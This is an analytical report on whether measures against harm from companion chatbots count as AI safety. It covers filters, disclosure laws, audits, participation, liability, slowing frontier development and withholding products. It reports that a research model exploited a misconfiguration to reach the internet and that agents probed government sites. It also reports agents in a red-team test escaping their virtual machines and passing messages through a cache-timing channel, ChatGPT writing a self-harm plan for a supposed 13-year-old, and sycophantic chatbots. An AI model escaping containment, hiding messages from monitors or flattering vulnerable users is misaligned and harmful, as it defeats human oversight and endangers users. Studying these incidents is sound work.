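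The responses closest to the model are training it not to flatter users or claim to miss them, and filtering messages about self-harm. The Singapore Consensus counts these measures as AI safety, and nearly everyone agrees. Kroll and colleagues, the main dissenters, class alignment, filters and adversarial testing as work on components, which they say is necessary but cannot establish that a system is safe.

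Filters sometimes fail even on the most obvious cases. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked ChatGPT about self-harm. ChatGPT produced a detailed plan and farewell messages. A better filter might have stopped that, but dependence is harder to filter because each message can be harmless on its own. For example, hearing a chatbot say every night that it enjoyed the evening might lead a lonely teenager to stop calling friends.

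Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, add that safety training becomes less effective in long conversations. They compare developers to carmakers, who must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when a contract forbids it. Long, emotional conversations with a companion chatbot are easy to foresee, so its developer cannot reasonably treat them as misuse.

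Training a chatbot to flatter less could still plausibly reduce the damage it does to a user's friendships. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI made conversations with other people feel less satisfying. But results from a few weeks may not carry over to a 13-year-old who has used the same chatbot for a year.

### The interface and support for users

A company can also change how people use a model without changing the model itself. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has imposed similar duties since January 2026. In September 2026, California's governor signed further bills that include limits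 on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues want AI safety to include psychological harm, and they use a limit on chat length as an example of a safety measure. Someone who restricts the field to catastrophes would not count it, because the harm it addresses is too small or too ordinary. Kroll and colleagues instead object that some measures of this kind make users responsible for noticing danger, as a reminder that the chatbot is software does.

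The reminder also seems poorly suited to addressing dependence. It corrects a false belief, but a teenager can know that a chatbot is a program and still rely on it. Someone who chats for two hours every night would see only the opening notice. A session limit would at least reduce the time spent, unless the user opened another app.

There is better evidence that an interface can change how a model affects people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made its messages shorter and slower. A developer could test whether the same limits make a companion chatbot less absorbing, though companionship differs from persuasion about a policy.

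### Organisational practice

A chatbot's developers may know how to make it less absorbing but have good commercial reasons not to. Kroll and colleagues would look first at what the company rewards. If managers earn bonuses when users spend more time in the app, a safety team that proposes session limits is asking them to accept smaller bonuses.

Only eight of the 831 mitigations in Saeri and colleagues' inventory protect against conflicts of interest, and these come from three of the 13 documents. *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online version of the inventory, gives examples that include limits on ownership stakes and protection against pressure from shareholders. The lawsuits allege a conflict of this kind between engagement and safety, which suggests that the frameworks cover such conflicts too little.

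Lawmakers have started to intervene in how these companies work. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) describes a September 2026 California law under which developers must examine how a model could harm children and explain what they did to remove those dangers. They must also let an independent auditor check their work. An outsider is useful because, according to the Knight essay, firms lack independence, have little expertise in what the public values, and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. Firms also tend to fit new duties into existing routines, which can filter out the information a regulator wanted them to find.

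An audit can also become one of the unproven rituals that Kroll and colleagues criticise. An auditor who only checks that a risk assessment exists does not learn whether teenagers are better off. To find out, someone would have to compare teenagers' wellbeing, or at least their use of the product, before and after the company made changes.

### Public participation

Another approach is to ask the public how AI should behave. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held group discussions of language model outputs with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. The discussions drew out views that a developer's staff might not have thought of. The study was about how to discover such views, so it does not show that a model trained on them would harm fewer people.

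*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used public input to train a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of rules for training. The resulting model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on the developer's own rules, and did equally well on language and mathematics.

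That is a real improvement, but Huang and colleagues measured it in the model. Their comparison also changed who wrote the rules and what the rules said. If the public's list emphasized fairness more, a developer could have achieved the same result by doing the same without consulting anyone. The case for participation therefore rests partly on legitimacy, meaning that people should have a say in rules that affect them, whether or not the model's scores improve.

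The *Research Agenda* treats both deliberation and methods for combining preferences as AI safety research. It acknowledges that no formula can decide who has a say, how to measure what people want or how to combine their answers. It also warns of "democracy washing", in which a company consults people but keeps all the power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on participation as safety research if it aims to reduce harm, but not if its only aim is legitimacy.

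All three questions are hard to answer for companion chatbots. Teenagers are at risk, but many might vote for a chatbot that flatters them, since participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred such chatbots. Their parents might vote for a ban. A process that included only adults would probably protect teenagers more, but it would give less weight to their views.

### Liability and regulation

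Krueger pointed out that liability cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to sue. But people injured by companion chatbots and their families can sue, and have done so. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that SB 243 lets people injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York left enforcement of its 2025 law to its attorney general. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, saying that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

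New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. According to The Indian Express's *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, a chatbot may not claim to be human, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, ask unprompted emotional questions or encourage secrecy. From January 2027 companies must check users' ages and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Courts can also order companies to delete AI models they trained on unlawfully collected data.

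The law regulates the model's behaviour, so it overlaps with alignment research, and a developer will probably comply by doing what a safety team would have suggested anyway. But the law does not define flattery, and Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The rule could be made more precise by comparing how many arguments a chatbot gives for and against what the user is leaning towards, as Conlon and Schwardmann did in their experiment on sycophancy. That measure would work for a decision about money, but it would not work for a chatbot that calls a teenager its best friend.

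One of the law's bans stops a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session. This makes it harder for the chatbot to imitate a close friend, but it could also prevent the chatbot from taking into account that the user talked about self-harm the day before, unless regulators allow an exception for emergencies.

It is too early to say whether these laws work. New York's bans start in January 2027, and companies do not have to send California their annual reports on crisis referrals until 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. Those reports will be hard to interpret, because a company may refer more teenagers to crisis services if its users are in worse condition or if its software has become better at detecting distress.

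Whether such laws count as AI safety depends on the source. The Singapore Consensus leaves policy out of its agenda but says that technical work is insufficient without it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers research projects, so it would include a study of New York's law but does not settle whether the law itself counts.

### Strengthening other institutions

Teenagers may depend on chatbots partly because they have nobody else to talk to. If so, more school counsellors or youth clubs might reduce the harm without any change to the technology.

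The Knight essay makes a similar argument with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities blamed a broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. Repairing the levee was worthwhile but not enough, because weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

Few inventories count this kind of response. The *Research Agenda* excluded new public institutions. Saeri and colleagues list 28 items under societal impact, but that subcategory covers assessing such effects and does not include hiring anyone to deal with them. Popchanovska and colleagues come closest, because their new subcategory of training and support includes counselling for victims and media literacy programmes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will gradually lose influence over their institutions. They would have to count this kind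 of response, because they see stronger institutions as the main defence.

A definition that included every such measure would have no obvious limit. Youth clubs also reduce crime and improve fitness, so we learn little about them by calling them AI safety. A narrower rule might count a counsellor only if the school hired them because of chatbots, but then the label would depend on the school's motive even though the effect on the pupil is the same. For a government with a fixed budget, the label matters less than whether counsellors help more than an age check at the same cost. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning extra counsellors to some schools and tracking how pupils use chatbots.

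### Slowing development

All these measures take the pace of AI development as given. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies argued that the pace is itself a danger, because companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and later counts are slightly higher. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

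Laura Weidinger, who led the work on the 2023 three-layer evaluation framework, signed the letter and warned against a "mindless race". The letter addresses competition between developers, which her framework had no layer for.

The signatories say that any company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The table shows how the dilemma works for two laboratories, using invented scores for how much each laboratory likes each outcome.

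| | Laboratory B slows | Laboratory B races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Laboratory A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. If each laboratory could see that the other was racing and respond at once, neither could expect to keep getting 4 for long. This is why the signatories want tools for coordination before anyone agrees to slow down.

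The model's prediction of what one company will do is too pessimistic, because OpenAI later paused training twice on its own. In August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September and resumed training on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the second pause to agents that had probed government websites, while EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* cites the company's explanation that a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The breach had presumably changed OpenAI's payoffs, since another one could bring lawsuits and new laws, and a pause of a few weeks gives rivals only a small lead.

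OpenAI describes "pacing" development as a safety measure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, including by pausing training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is OpenAI's own account, and a developer could use the same language for a delay that had commercial causes.

The August pause did not prevent the September incident, so time alone was not enough. OpenAI used the second pause to cut frontier training off from the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company then had agents attack the new setup. The agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a way to pass messages by timing how quickly data loaded from a processor's cache. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. A pause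 therefore seems useful when a company already knows what it wants to repair, though these repairs are too recent to show that accidents have become rarer.

Some critics think the letter asks for too little. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a post promoting a book, argues that the industry aims to make human workers obsolete, and that a pause button is inadequate because people should reject that aim altogether. More than 50,000 people have signed a separate call from the Future of Life Institute for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

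Others think slowing down is a mistake. President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it. The Knight essay reports a more developed argument, that controls on models in general hold back useful applications, scientific research and competition while preventing little harm. This argument is persuasive for companion chatbots. A pause in frontier training would do nothing for a teenager who depends on an existing chatbot, and it would delay any better model that might replace that chatbot. The argument is much less persuasive for accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. A developer that stops building and testing more capable models also stops running the experiments that cause such accidents.

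### Not deploying

The simplest response to dependence on chatbots is to restrict access. After lawsuits, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

The inventories count refusal as a safety measure mainly when it comes from a developer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's examples include vetoes on deployment, triggers for pausing it and bans on high-stakes applications. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their documents focus less on purchasers, users and affected communities. A school that decides not to buy a chatbot for its pupils reduces the same risk, but its decision is not on the list.

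Governments can also refuse to allow certain AI systems or uses. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses, and Chen and Metcalf want to ban AI from decisions about public benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that in the United States, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

Withdrawing a chatbot stops the harm it causes, but a teenager who loses one can open another, perhaps from a company with weaker safeguards, so the total effect depends on what else is available. New York's law reduces this problem by covering general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as those sold as companions, so it also affects pupils who use general chatbots for homework. Tech:NYC, an industry group quoted in The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*, objects that protecting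 children "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn".

### The tests people apply

People who disagree about whether these measures belong to AI safety usually apply different tests. The table applies three of these tests to measures from the chatbot case and to the training pauses.

| Measure | Is it research? | Does it change the AI system? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
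| Train a chatbot to flatter less | Yes, if the method is new | Yes | The developer |
| Remind users that it is not human | No | Only if the system includes the interface | The developer, under state law |
| Audit a company's risk assessment | No | Not directly | An independent auditor |
| Let injured users sue | No | Not directly | Legislators and courts |
| Hire more school counsellors | No | No | Schools and governments |
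| Pause frontier training | No | No, but it delays a future one | The developer, or governments together |
| Close open-ended chat to minors | No | The product, but not the model | The developer |

The *Research Agenda* counted an idea as a safety measure only if it was research. This test suits a journal or a university funder, but it would exclude even a company's decision to shut down a dangerous product.

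Whether a measure changes the AI system depends on where the system boundary is drawn. Only the first row qualifies if the system is just the model, but every row does if the system also includes the company and the school. Asking whether a measure changes the system therefore cannot settle an argument between people who draw the boundary in different places.

The table leaves out a fourth test, how severe the harm is, because it concerns the risk and not the measure. The same technique can be used to block instructions for a weapon and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework would track only the weapon risk, since it reserves "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. That threshold helps a company decide what to watch most closely, but it is a poor reason to say that a self-harm filter is not a safety measure, since self-harm can also be fatal.

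The test of authority is whether the people taking an action have the standing to take it. Kroll and colleagues raised this issue when they objected to treating developers as the experts on their products' effects on society. The Knight essay proposes that taking part in managing a model's risks should not depend on owning the model, so that outsiders with relevant expertise can help choose the measures. Developers can reply that they understand their models best and can change them fastest.

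How people classify a change also depends on who decides to make it. If a company trains its chatbot to stop flattering children, most people would call that alignment, but if New York orders the company to do it, they would call it regulation. The effect on a child who uses the chatbot is the same, but the order also applies to competitors that would not have made the change themselves.
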